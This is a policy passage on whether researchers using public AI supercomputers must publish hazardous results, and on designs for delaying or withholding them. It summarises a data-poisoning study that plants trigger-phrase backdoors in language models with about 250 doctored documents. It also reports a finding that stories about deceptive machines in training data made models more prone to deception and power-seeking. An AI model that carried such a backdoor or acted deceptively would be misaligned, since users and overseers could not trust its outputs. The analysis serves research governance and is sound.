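Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their methods private because they had not promised anyone a paper. If a university group with free computing time on Isambard-AI found a similar weakness in a code that banks use, it could also announce that the weakness exists and name a safer code. That would help the banks, but Bristol's terms would still oblige the group to share its method, because the method is also a result. A NAIRR team would have the same problem, but a team at NERSC could lawfully publish nothing.

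Withholding the method would also hurt the university group more, because a doctoral student needs a thesis that examiners can read, while a company pays its researchers whether or not they publish. Stanford's *Openness in Research* policy prohibits secret theses and, with narrow exceptions, any contract that restrains the university from disclosing research results. A university with such a policy could not easily accept an NSA veto even if its researchers wanted one.

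The group would then have to keep the withheld method secret. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security around their most capable models, whereas a university group works on a shared machine, often with members from several countries. In the United States, such a group might also need export licences to keep discussing the method with its foreign members. Companies have a similar problem. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it.

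Some university teams may never reach this point, because a NAIRR grant can consist of credit for a commercial model, and both companies are adding safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used codes. The safeguards could also block academics who test such codes. A team that runs an open model on a public supercomputer would not face these safeguards, so the most sensitive work may move to the machines whose terms require publication.

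The companies could also consult officials about what to disclose and when. Similarly, NSF told Adleman in 1980 whom to notify and how long to wait. Neither the NAIRR call nor Bristol's terms include an equivalent. Sixty days would help a team that needed advice on whether its result was dangerous, but it would not be long enough for banks to replace a code.

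## Five cases where publishing and security may conflict

Critics of publication conditions could put their case as an argument with three premises:

1. The access terms require users to publish their results.
2. Some research on public computers produces hazardous results.
3. No other rule keeps those results off the machines or out of print.

If all three are true of the same project, its team must publish a hazardous result. They must apply to the same project because publication terms vary so much. For example, a strict promise to publish at Bristol doesn't matter if the dangerous finding comes from NERSC, whose contract allows a team not to publish.

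### Controlled code and data

An aerospace group that wants to use AI to speed up a rocket-engine simulation may need to use a program on the export control list. American law could require a licence before a foreign colleague sees the code. The group would have to raise the issue before starting work on most public machines.

NERSC refuses controlled code without prior approval for practical as well as legal reasons. It relies mainly on passwords and ordinary file permissions to control who can read files, and it provides no explicit encryption on its networks. It also generally admits foreign users, including those working from abroad, so one wrong permission setting could expose a controlled program to people in dozens of countries.

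In this case the terms and the law agree, and NERSC decides before any work begins, so another rule does keep the material off the machine. INCITE does allow controlled code, but a team can usually publish a simulation's results without publishing the program, so the conflict there is small too.

Isambard-AI depends more on its users. The University of Bristol bars work above OFFICIAL, the lowest of Britain's three security classifications, and users may move data only to and from locations that the university or UKRI has approved. But it has no general ban on export-controlled code. Users have to know that a program is controlled, and a new researcher who brings a file from a previous job may not know this. This mistake would break export law even if the team never published a paper.

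There seems to be no public record of a team at either centre having to choose between publishing and obeying export law because of code it brought in.

### A security flaw found midway

Screening at entry cannot catch a danger that nobody expects. For example, a British university group could be training a model on Isambard-AI to review software for mistakes when, in the fifth month, the model finds an unknown fault in a database that hospitals use and writes a working attack on it.

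Bristol's terms require the group to share its useful results but set no deadline, so the group can tell the supplier, wait for a fix and then publish. No British law requires it to publish sooner. If its write-up includes technology for making intrusion software, export law may require a licence before it sends the details abroad.

Security firms already limit what they publish about faults that may not be fixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could discover new faults in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company was disclosing the faults to the affected parties. It describes them only in general terms because some might still be present in products that people use. Irregular was not using public compute and had not promised a full account. The Bristol group could also withhold the details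 at first, but would eventually have to publish them.

Two other clauses could restrict the group's work before it writes anything. Users of Isambard-AI must keep to the project described in their application, and they may not misuse the system by, for example, sending malicious software. NERSC forbids its users to introduce or use malicious software at all. The group might therefore need permission, or a different machine, to test the attack and find out how serious the fault is.

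Delaying publication solves the problem only if somebody can repair the fault. The best-documented security finding from Isambard-AI concerns a weakness with no single supplier to repair it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Anthropic, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, studied how an attacker could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, in a language model. The attacker would put doctored pages online and wait for a developer to collect them as training data. The researchers thank the team that runs Isambard-AI in the paper.

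In the main experiment they trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents in the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random words, so that a model that learned the pattern would respond to the phrase with gibberish. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the data.

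Anthropic acknowledged that publishing this might encourage attackers, but gave its reasons for doing so. An attacker has to plant the documents before the developer inspects the data, so a developer who knows about the danger can still respond. Attackers also find it harder to get any page into a training set than to write enough pages, and a backdoor must survive the developer's later training. This reasoning is persuasive for a backdoor that produces gibberish, but would be less so for one that made a model write insecure code. Anthropic did not know whether 250 documents would be enough for that.

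The researchers themselves decided that publication would do more good than harm, so their promise to Bristol did not conflict with their judgement. If they had decided the opposite, the terms would have required them to publish, since the result is useful to anyone who trains a model, and no British law would clearly have stopped them. They could have warned the largest developers privately, but universities and small firms that also train models on text from the internet would have missed the warning.

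### A model that designs biology

The British *AI open access call* of 2026 made engineering biology, the redesign of living things for practical uses, one of its six priority areas. Its largest allocation could train a model with nearly as much computing as Evo 2 required. A team could plausibly use that allocation to build a model that proposes changes to viruses, perhaps to make them better at carrying medicines into cells. The same model might also propose changes that help a virus escape vaccines.

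Bristol's promise to publish would bind an academic team unless UKRI's offer letter replaced it, and the promise presumably covers the model's weights. British law prohibits developing biological weapons but does not stop scientists from publishing a design tool merely because someone could misuse it. Export controls could apply if the model counted as technology for producing a listed pathogen, but that would be hard to establish for a general tool.

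Before the project starts, other applicants score it, including its plan for handling ethical issues. UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade make the final decision. The scorers may know nothing about biosecurity. Peer scoring also shows competitors a potentially dangerous plan before any expert has judged how dangerous it is. The guidance provides for no further review after the award, and the team decides what to release.

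Public machines already train biological models of this size. According to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, the company Prima Mente used a million GPU hours on Isambard-AI for Pleiades 2, a model with 100 billion weights, two and a half times as many as Evo 2. The company is building it to tell apart about 25 subtypes of Alzheimer's disease, using data that include fragments of brain cells found in patients' blood. The patient data are sensitive, but the model would be little help to someone who wanted to make a pathogen. Yet it used about twelve times the GPU hours needed to cross the revoked American threshold for biological models, so officials who relied on such a threshold would have spent their time reviewing a dementia test.

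There appears to be no record of a hazardous design model built on a public computer. If an academic team did build one on Isambard-AI, all three premises would probably hold. The terms would call for publishing the weights, no law would clearly forbid it, and there would be no fix to wait for before release. The team could reduce the danger by leaving human viruses out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did, but it would have to do so before training the model.

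### Tests by the AI Security Institute

The grant terms for Isambard-AI name AISI as a user under an earlier name, the Frontier Model Taskforce. The promise to disseminate useful results applies to every "Authorised User", which the terms reproduced by the University of Bristol define as anyone Bristol or UKRI has approved. That seems to include AISI's staff. The terms rule out commercial use of the taskforce's work but make no exception for its sensitive findings.

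Government policy allows for secrecy. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource and called for it to share its findings with other countries "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". The paper argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. The Official Secrets Act 1989 restricts what government employees and contractors may disclose about defence and security, and it would override a promise to publish.

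In practice, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses what to release and to whom. It shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It releases less to the public, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the trends it had seen in two years of testing.

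The institute has two documented projects on Isambard-AI, and neither tested how much help a model could give an attacker. One was the poisoning study. In the other, Geodesic Research, working with AISI, trained language models from scratch on data that included invented news, articles and fiction about AI. Stories about deceptive machines made the models more prone to deception and power-seeking, while favourable stories had the opposite effect, even at only 0.1 per cent of the data. Someone could deliberately use the unfavourable stories to make a model behave badly. But developers gain more than attackers do from knowing about the effect, and the University of Bristol reports that OpenAI has used Geodesic's data in its own experiments.

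A test of a dangerous capability would leave more sensitive records, such as a model's answers to questions about weapons. AISI probably runs most tests of closed models through the companies that own them. Bristol accepts work only up to OFFICIAL, so the most secret work would run on other machines. That leaves tests that put unclassified questions to open models. If AISI ran those on Isambard-AI, the terms, read literally, would require it to publish the answers. UKRI, itself a public body, would be very unlikely to insist on that.

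Recent American experience suggests that an official tester may be more likely to publish too little than too much. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). The centre still published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its staff had also been informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' version of the same Associated Press story (*AP sources*, 2026), which gives the centre's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

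A promise to disseminate could help if ministers ever told AISI to stop publishing, because Bristol's terms would give its researchers a written reason to release at least the scores. The reason would be weak, since the government funds both sides of the agreement, but CAISI's staff are not known to have had even a weak one.

### Defence projects

Openness requirements are most awkward when the same government asks for military research. In June 2025 the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* invited proposals to use Isambard-AI for "AI for defence and national security". Applicants had to come from universities or public research organisations and had one week to answer 17 questions. An independent panel of AI researchers judged the answers on fit with the call, ambition and the team's experience with large-scale computing. None of the criteria covered security or whether a team could publish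 its results.

A team that won computer time to improve the detection of enemy drones would have had to promise Bristol that it would release all its results. Those would include any list of the conditions in which the detector fails, which an enemy could use to avoid detection. The team might also need an export licence to publish. The panel's role ends with the award, so the team and any military partner would have to decide what to withhold, and Bristol could in theory object.

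The team could publish its general method and keep the list of failures private, as most defence researchers would, but that would still break the promise as written. The conflict therefore exists in the written terms, and the government created it by inviting the work without changing them. It is less clear whether the conflict has ever affected anyone. Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects in its first year, and none of the ten that the University of Bristol chose to describe is a defence project. No published dispute over a defence result from the machine has come to light.

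NERSC avoids the problem by forbidding any military or defence use of its computers. American scientists who want to do such work must use other computers, such as the armed forces' own.

The European Union has moved in the same direction as Britain. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), adopted in December, kept the rule that Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, pays only for civil research, with an exception for a fund that supports start-ups. But it opened several other budgets further to dual-use and defence work. It gave the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for digital infrastructure, the added aims of supporting dual-use projects and building and running AI Factories and gigafactories. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that gigafactories "should become key infrastructure" for the use of AI in defence technologies.

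EuroHPC draws on both Horizon Europe, which is restricted to civil research, and the Digital Europe Programme, which now supports military uses. In its July 2025 proposal to add gigafactories to EuroHPC's tasks, the European Commission planned to take up to €1.66 billion from Horizon Europe and up to €2.01 billion from Digital Europe (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)414*, 2025). One machine could thus receive money from both programmes.

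The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) controls who takes part more closely than what they publish. Under its operative articles, officials may limit calls for dual-use technology, and the computers those calls pay for, to organisations based in member states and controlled from there. The restrictions must be proportionate and strictly necessary. The amendments to the Digital Europe Programme neither require users to publish nor forbid it. A French firm could therefore pass every security check and then post its model online, unless export law or its contract prevented it.

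Under the Commission's proposal, EuroHPC's governing board would set the conditions for the EU's share of gigafactory time, including special rules for projects of strategic importance. According to the European Parliament's summary, the amendment also requires the board to reserve time for EU-funded research and for small companies and entities that work under the open science principle. Defence firms and open-science groups may therefore use the same gigafactory, but this need not cause a conflict, because the board can set different terms for each. A conflict would arise if a university did dual-use research on time reserved for open science. EU law might then require an export licence for the paper, as the Dutch government decided it did for Fouchier's. Most gigafactories do not exist yet, and there is no recorded European case of this kind.

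### Loose wording and weak enforcement

Defenders of the present terms can reply that these conflicts are mostly theoretical, because the wording is loose and no operator is known to have punished anyone for failing to publish. A university that sued its users for refusing to release an attack on hospitals would damage its reputation far more than the refusal had. On this view, the first premise is false in practice, because a team can simply withhold a dangerous result.

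The reply is partly convincing, since nobody is likely to force a British biologist to publish a dangerous model. But if the terms do not settle whether to publish, the researcher decides, and there are reasons to doubt that this is safer.

Suppose ten teams separately make the same dangerous discovery, and each is 90 per cent likely to keep it private. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it private is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so it is more likely than not that somebody publishes even though every team is cautious. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Teams that read the same journals and talk to one another will often reach the same decision, which reduces the risk but does not remove it, because one optimistic team is enough to make the discovery public.

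Vague terms also have the most effect on careful groups, because careless ones never read them. A careful group will see that it promised to release all results, with no exception for dangerous ones, and may conclude that it has to publish. Its members have their own reasons to publish, since a paper helps them find jobs and win more computing time.

Like the cryptographers of 1980, users of public compute may know little about what a hostile intelligence service can already do. Someone at AISI might know, but Bristol's terms include no instruction to ask. Bristol may pass details of a project to UKRI or the government, but this does not give the team a way to get advice. If a team writes to UKRI about its finding, the public can request that record under the Freedom of Information Act, though exemptions would probably prevent the release of a dangerous record.

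One argument for still trusting researchers is that they understand their own work better than a committee would and can decide in days. The American biosecurity board took four months to change its mind about the influenza papers. The poisoning study also shows that a team can weigh the danger openly and decide sensibly.

That team, however, had unusual help from its partners, which included a government body that studies attacks on AI and a company that trains some of the largest models and would have to defend them. A doctoral student with 10,000 free GPU hours has made the same promise to Bristol but may have only a supervisor to consult.

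## Ways to combine open results with security limits

A student who gets a dangerous result on a free allocation of computing time needs someone to consult and permission to delay publication. No public computer's access terms provide both, but funders, health-data services and software security teams already use rules that a computing programme could adapt. These rules differ in who judges the danger, how much they burden researchers whose work is harmless, and how easily a team could use them to hide a failure. In American programmes, a team that gives someone else a veto over its papers can also lose its research exemption from export controls.

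### Screening proposals before allocation

Britain's AI Research Resource asks applicants for large allocations how they will manage the ethical issues their projects raise, and scores the answer under one of four criteria. For a call that closed in December 2025, the UK government used appointed panellists to score applications. They were AI researchers, other scientists and specialists in high-performance computing. Under the *AI open access call* of 2026, applicants scored each other's proposals. Neither group had to include anyone who knew much about pathogens or cyberattacks.

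The 2026 application form also covers "trusted research", UKRI's programme for protecting international collaborations, but assessors do not score that part. UKRI may ask applicants to identify the risks in a partnership and the controls they would use. The University of Bristol can run its own due-diligence checks. Users warrant that their answers are accurate, so a false answer breaches the contract. These checks mostly concern who takes part and where the data go. A team with no foreign partners could pass them even if it planned to train a model on attack techniques.

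UKRI's smallest allocations get the lightest screening. Its Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU hours after a "light touch" review by one member of staff, who checks, among other things, whether anyone has raised concerns about the project's compliance information. Applicants wait two months at most. This seems proportionate for training a new model, since 10,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI would supply about 1.3 × 10²² operations at 35 per cent of peak speed, roughly an eighth of the revoked American threshold for biological models. But retraining an existing model takes far less computation. Teaching a downloaded model with 30 billion weights from a billion units of new text takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, under 2 per cent of a Gateway award, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per unit of data.

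Closer screening would mostly flag harmless projects. Suppose 1,000 teams apply in a year and five of their projects are dangerous. A specialist who flags four of those five and one in 20 of the rest will flag about 54 projects, of which about 50 are harmless. That many false alarms is acceptable if a flag leads to a conversation and a short delay, but not if it leads to a refusal.

Screening also misses dangers that emerge later, such as when a model built to check code turns out to write attacks. The terms of the grant that paid for Isambard-AI, as reproduced by the University of Bristol, require the university to check its partners again when the people involved change or when outside events might alter the risk. A similar rule for users could help by requiring a team to report back when its project develops in an unexpected way.

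In the United States, a project keeps its research exemption if the operator only accepts or rejects it at screening. The team may lose the exemption if the operator accepts the project on condition that only citizens take part or that an official approves the paper. Screening happens before a team has results, so the team cannot use it to hide a poor one, but applicants may learn to describe risky plans in bland language.

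### Separate open and secure tiers

A programme can also run two services, one for ordinary research and one with stricter controls on users and files. NAIRR has been split this way since its launch. The Department of Energy's *DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure* (2024) announced that the department would lead NAIRR Secure with the National Institutes of Health, alongside NAIRR Open. Researchers would use Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer that the department kept running until October 2024 for the purpose, and CITADEL, a system for analysing veterans' health records without exposing them.

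NAIRR Secure is still mainly about privacy. NSF describes its subject as research on "controlled-access data", meaning data that only approved researchers may use. Its private partners include Datavant, which links patients' records without revealing their identities, and Palantir, whose software supports a national collection of clinical data. Columbia University's list of the pilot's goals includes making tools work across the secure and open services, but none of the goals concerns dangerous results.

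Privacy risks and dangerous research call for different checks. In a study of cancer records, the inputs are sensitive and the paper should be public, so the operator checks that no patient's details leave the system. In a project that trains a model to attack water plants, the inputs may all be public and the danger is in the output. An official who searches that output only for names and dates of birth would let a working attack through.

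The same physical and technical protections could serve both purposes, and American universities are building more of them. The University of California, San Francisco's *Cybersecurity Update for Approved Users of NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data* explains that agreements signed since 25 January 2025 require researchers to keep such data, and anything derived from them, on systems that meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. It warns that compliance may raise a project's costs. Bruch (2026) reported in *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center had opened a service that meets the standard. A federal statute reproduced by GovInfo also provides for a pilot of secure computing enclaves at three institutions to protect federally funded research data.

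UK LLC, a British health-data service, shows how much a secure tier can restrict its users. It lets approved researchers analyse data from long-running population studies inside a locked-down system. In December 2025, researchers could ask to bring AI models in but could not take any out, because a model trained on participants' data might reveal something about them. By May 2026, UK LLC had also banned bringing models in. These rules suit a service whose users mostly want statistics, but a university team that spent a million GPU hours in such a system could publish a paper about its model and never release the model itself.

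Many teams also have to choose a tier before they know whether their results will be dangerous. A team that expects this can apply for the secure service, but one that finds a dangerous result unexpectedly will already have its files on the open machine, with the ordinary passwords and permissions. It would need a quick way to move its work to the secure service. NAIRR's interest in connecting the two services could help, if the operators extended it to dangerous results.

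The EU's planned gigafactories may divide users by how open they are. Under the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), open-science users would get reserved time and priority in scheduling, so a dangerous project that promised openness would get computing time sooner.

In the United States, a secure tier for private data should not affect the exemption for a team's findings, because the team can still publish them after removing personal details. A secure tier for dangerous results would be riskier, because an operator that decided what could leave the system could in effect veto publication. Secrecy also makes poor work harder to detect, since outsiders can't rerun the analysis. The operator could reduce that problem by admitting a second team to repeat the analysis.

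### Written exceptions

The 2021 regulation that set up Horizon Europe makes open access to research data the general rule, under the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". It lists acceptable reasons for closing data, including privacy, confidentiality, trade secrets, the EU's competitive interests and security rules. A team that keeps data closed must justify this in its data management plan, which explains how it will store and share data. The standard grant agreement also requires teams to publicise their results as soon as feasible, subject to similar restrictions.

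UKRI's phrase "as open as possible, and as secure as necessary" sounds almost the same as Horizon Europe's rule on sharing data, but it applies to choosing partners. This difference could matter for a British team that has both a Horizon Europe grant and time on Isambard-AI. The grant would let the team withhold a dataset for security reasons, but Bristol's terms would still require it to release all results.

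One weakness of Horizon Europe's exceptions as a model for dangerous results is that "security rules" refers to rules that already exist. The wording therefore gives less help to a team whose result is dangerous but legal to publish than to one whose result the law already restricts. The European Commission's guidance to help research organisations recognise work that might need an export licence has the same limit. A biologist with an alarming design that isn't on a control list would have to rely on the regulation's general reference to "other constraints".

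The other weakness is that the team decides first what to withhold. Researchers know their own results, and honest teams only have to write a few paragraphs of explanation. But commercial interests are listed alongside security as a reason to withhold results, and few people outside the project will ever read its data management plan. A team whose method mostly failed could cite a vague security concern and leave out the failures, so a written exception should cover particular details and never the number of failures.

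An American funder could safely copy the European approach if it let the research team decide what to withhold, because only the withheld material would then lose the research exemption.

### Delay and coordinated disclosure

Software researchers usually solve the problem by delaying publication. In *coordinated disclosure*, the person who finds a fault tells the supplier privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for faults in widely used software, normally gives suppliers 90 days. The deadline stops a supplier from ignoring the report forever, and the researcher can still publish a paper.

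A leak can end a publication delay early. Suppose researchers use an AI model to find a critical flaw in a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. They report it privately, but word gets out before the fix is ready. Attackers could then look for the flaw while the developers were repairing it, and some website owners might have to limit access to their sites until they could install the fix.

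Such a leak could do more damage than it would have a few years ago, because a rumour that a program has a critical flaw now gives anyone with a capable model a good place to look. A leak also becomes more likely as more people have to know. If 50 people need advance notice and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 40 per cent. Only two people may need to know about a fault in one small program, but a weakness in a widely used programming language involves its developers, its distributors and the largest websites.

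Still, a private report lets developers start on a fix before the public knows. A delay can be useful even when it ends early, as long as someone is using it to prepare a fix.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed extending coordinated disclosure from software faults to the abilities of AI models. Anyone who found a dangerous ability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to defenders, such as agencies responsible for power grids or public health, before the public heard about them. Congress would choose the coordinator, and the president or Congress would choose a lead agency for each kind of threat.

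Their two examples show why delays have to vary in length. In one, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and the company use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. Officials cannot patch people's immune systems, so they would track the field and develop countermeasures gradually. A 90-day deadline might suit the first example but would be nearly arbitrary in the second.

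The proposal suits public compute fairly well because it covers independent researchers as well as companies. It also asks AI developers to give outsiders a way to report dangerous capabilities. But a university team that trained its own model would be both the developer and the finder, with nobody obvious to tell. The experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed widely agreed that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Under a vague definition, nervous teams could flood a coordinator with trivial reports, while teams that feared legal trouble stayed silent.

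The main drawback for honest researchers is lost time. A three-month delay can make a doctoral student miss a conference or let a rival publish first. A programme could reduce the harm by recording the date of the discovery and accepting a confidential report as output when the team applies for more computing. A delay with a fixed end is also the hardest arrangement to exploit for hiding bad work, because everything is eventually published. In the United States, a delay the team chooses is less likely to jeopardise the export-law exemption than one the funder imposes, though the law is not entirely clear about either.

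### Managed access to weights and data

If an output would be too dangerous to publish however long the team waited, the team can let approved users work with it without publishing it. Some developers keep a model's weights on their own server and let users query the model over the internet. Others let users log in to a locked-down machine, or send them a copy under contract. Outsiders can check a model most thoroughly if they have a copy, but the developer loses control of that copy.

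Newer tools let researchers check some results without a copy of the data. OpenMined, a non-profit that offers its software to NAIRR users, says the software lets groups analyse data they cannot share directly and test AI systems on private questions without exposing the questions. A team that had measured whether models give useful advice on making pathogens could use such software to let other laboratories repeat the test and confirm the scores without seeing the questions.

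Paying for managed access is harder for a university than for a company. A model with 40 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 80 gigabytes and fits on one or two AI chips. Running two chips all year takes 17,520 GPU hours, which costs about £35,000 at £2 an hour. Most allocations end within 12 months, so a university team would lose its free chips about when other researchers read its paper and asked for access. Someone would also have to vet applicants and watch for misuse. A funder could solve much of this by hosting withheld models itself, which would cost little compared with training them.

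Legal problems are harder to fix. American officials planned something similar for the influenza papers and gave up, partly because countries had different laws on restricted material. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that export rules may treat AI models, algorithms and training data as software or technology. A British university would therefore have to check the rules before sending weights to an approved colleague in Brazil. An American university also loses the research exemption for any model it withholds, and in June 2026 the US government treated even remote use of a model as an export.

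The fairness of managed access depends on who decides which applicants get in. A team that controls the list could admit friendly colleagues and refuse a known critic, and nobody else could check whether its model worked as claimed. Excluding critics would be much harder if the funder held the list, published the number of refusals and let rejected applicants appeal. The funder would then need people who could distinguish critics from spies, and a small computing programme may not have them.

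### The Genesis Mission

The US government has put many of these controls into one national platform. President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, cloud services, scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. The order requires the platform to meet security standards, including the rules on classified information. Outside collaborators must comply with export controls, and the department must apply "the highest standards of vetting" to everyone who seeks access.

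The order treats publication as desirable but does not require it. The Energy Secretary must report publications, among other results, to the President each year. The order also calls for policies on trade secrets and ownership, so companies can expect to keep some results private. It does not name anyone to judge whether a result is too dangerous to release.

In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary written soon after the order, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out that it left open who could use the platform, how officials would vet users, and whether the platform would serve science broadly or mainly national security. They also noted that federal rules can govern government-funded research, but it is unclear what would govern a private scientist who used a federal model in an independent laboratory.

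The programme has since grown quickly. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that about 15 agencies had joined and committed more than $5 billion, and that companies had pledged another $2.5 billion, partly as computing and model access. A consortium of outside organisations grew from about 40 members in July to around 70 in November.

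Some Genesis Mission research could raise questions about publication. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. One will build AI tools for designing enzymes. Another, led by Fermilab, will use AI to design chips that survive in space and under high radiation, a type that has long been on export control lists. A third will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for engineering crops and microbes.

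The department also wants to release models, and in August it asked researchers and companies for advice on building open-weight models under the programme (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). Vetting users does little to control a model that anyone can download, so somebody would have to judge whether each model is safe to release. The department is better placed than most to do this because it already employs specialists in nuclear and biological security.

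Such a platform requires paperwork from honest researchers and may also cost them money. Large universities have offices that handle security vetting, while a small college may have one overworked administrator. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, who directs the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Wilkinson reports that both chambers of Congress declined to set aside the $1.2 billion the White House had requested for the department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Tight funding could leave too few people to vet users quickly.

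University teams on the platform could lose their research exemption under the agreements they sign, because the order leaves room for citizenship limits and official approval of papers. Poor work could also stay hidden more easily on the platform than on NAIRR, because a company can invoke trade secrecy and the order does not require the yearly report to be public.

### The designs compared

| Design | US research exemption | Who judges the danger | Cost to honest researchers | Could it hide poor work? |
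|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening proposals | Kept, unless approval comes with limits on staff or papers | Panels, fellow applicants or officials | Forms, and delay for projects wrongly flagged | No, because there are no results yet |
| Secure tier | Kept for private data, at risk if the operator controls which results leave | The operator | Extra expense, and sometimes no way to release a model | Yes, unless a second team can repeat the work |
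| Written exception | Kept for the project, lost for what the team withholds | The team | A written explanation | Yes, easily, if nobody checks the explanation |
| Delay and disclosure | Probably kept if the team chooses the delay | The team, with the supplier or a coordinator | Weeks or months, and the risk that a rival publishes first | Only until the deadline |
| Managed access | Lost for the withheld output | Whoever controls the list of users | Hosting, vetting and export licences | Yes, if the team can refuse critics |
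| National platform | Depends on each agreement | Not settled by the Genesis order | Vetting, which is hardest on small institutions | Yes, through trade secrecy |

Delaying publication suits most software faults, and managed access suits the rare model or dataset that will stay dangerous for years. Both work better when the research team can get outside advice and has a written right to withhold details. Screening can identify some of the teams likely to need that advice.

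### An illustrative clause

The draft below, which no programme uses, illustrates how a funder could combine several of these designs in its access terms.

The terms of use could require users to publish their results but let them delay or withhold dangerous details. A user who reasonably believes that a result could materially help someone cause mass harm would tell a named adviser before publishing it, at first describing the kind of danger but not the method. The adviser would reply with reasons within 14 days. The advice would not bind the user, who could publish if no reply came in that time. A user who withheld details would review that decision every six months and would still publish, within a year, what the project tested, how many attempts it made and how many failed. The user could leave a fact out of this account only if the adviser agreed that the fact was itself dangerous. A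 reviewer with no stake in the project would compare the account with the full record and state publicly whether it was fair. A user who followed these rules would have met every duty to publish in the terms, and the funder would not count the withheld details against the user in later applications.

The 14-day period comes from the Energy Department's standard agreement for its computing centres, which gives neither side a veto over the other's papers. Copying this arrangement should not endanger the exemption for the whole project, though a cautious American university would still ask BIS. Under the fifth and sixth parts, a team could withhold the prompts that defeated its safety method but would have to report how often the method failed, even if the result was embarrassing.

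The adviser would be easier to find in Britain, where the AI Security Institute already tests models for dangerous abilities and works with UKRI's machines. The institute's American counterpart had no permanent leader in November, so NAIRR might do better with a group at one of the Energy Department's laboratories. Either body would need staff who could answer within two weeks, and would have to protect the reports it received, since a collection of dangerous findings would be worth stealing.

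Bristol could not adopt the clause without UKRI's agreement. The clause also would not stop a team determined to publish, which would have to wait at most 14 days and could then ignore the advice. Officials could still use classification or export law in an extreme case. A binding veto would stop more teams, but in the United States harmless projects could also lose their exemption.
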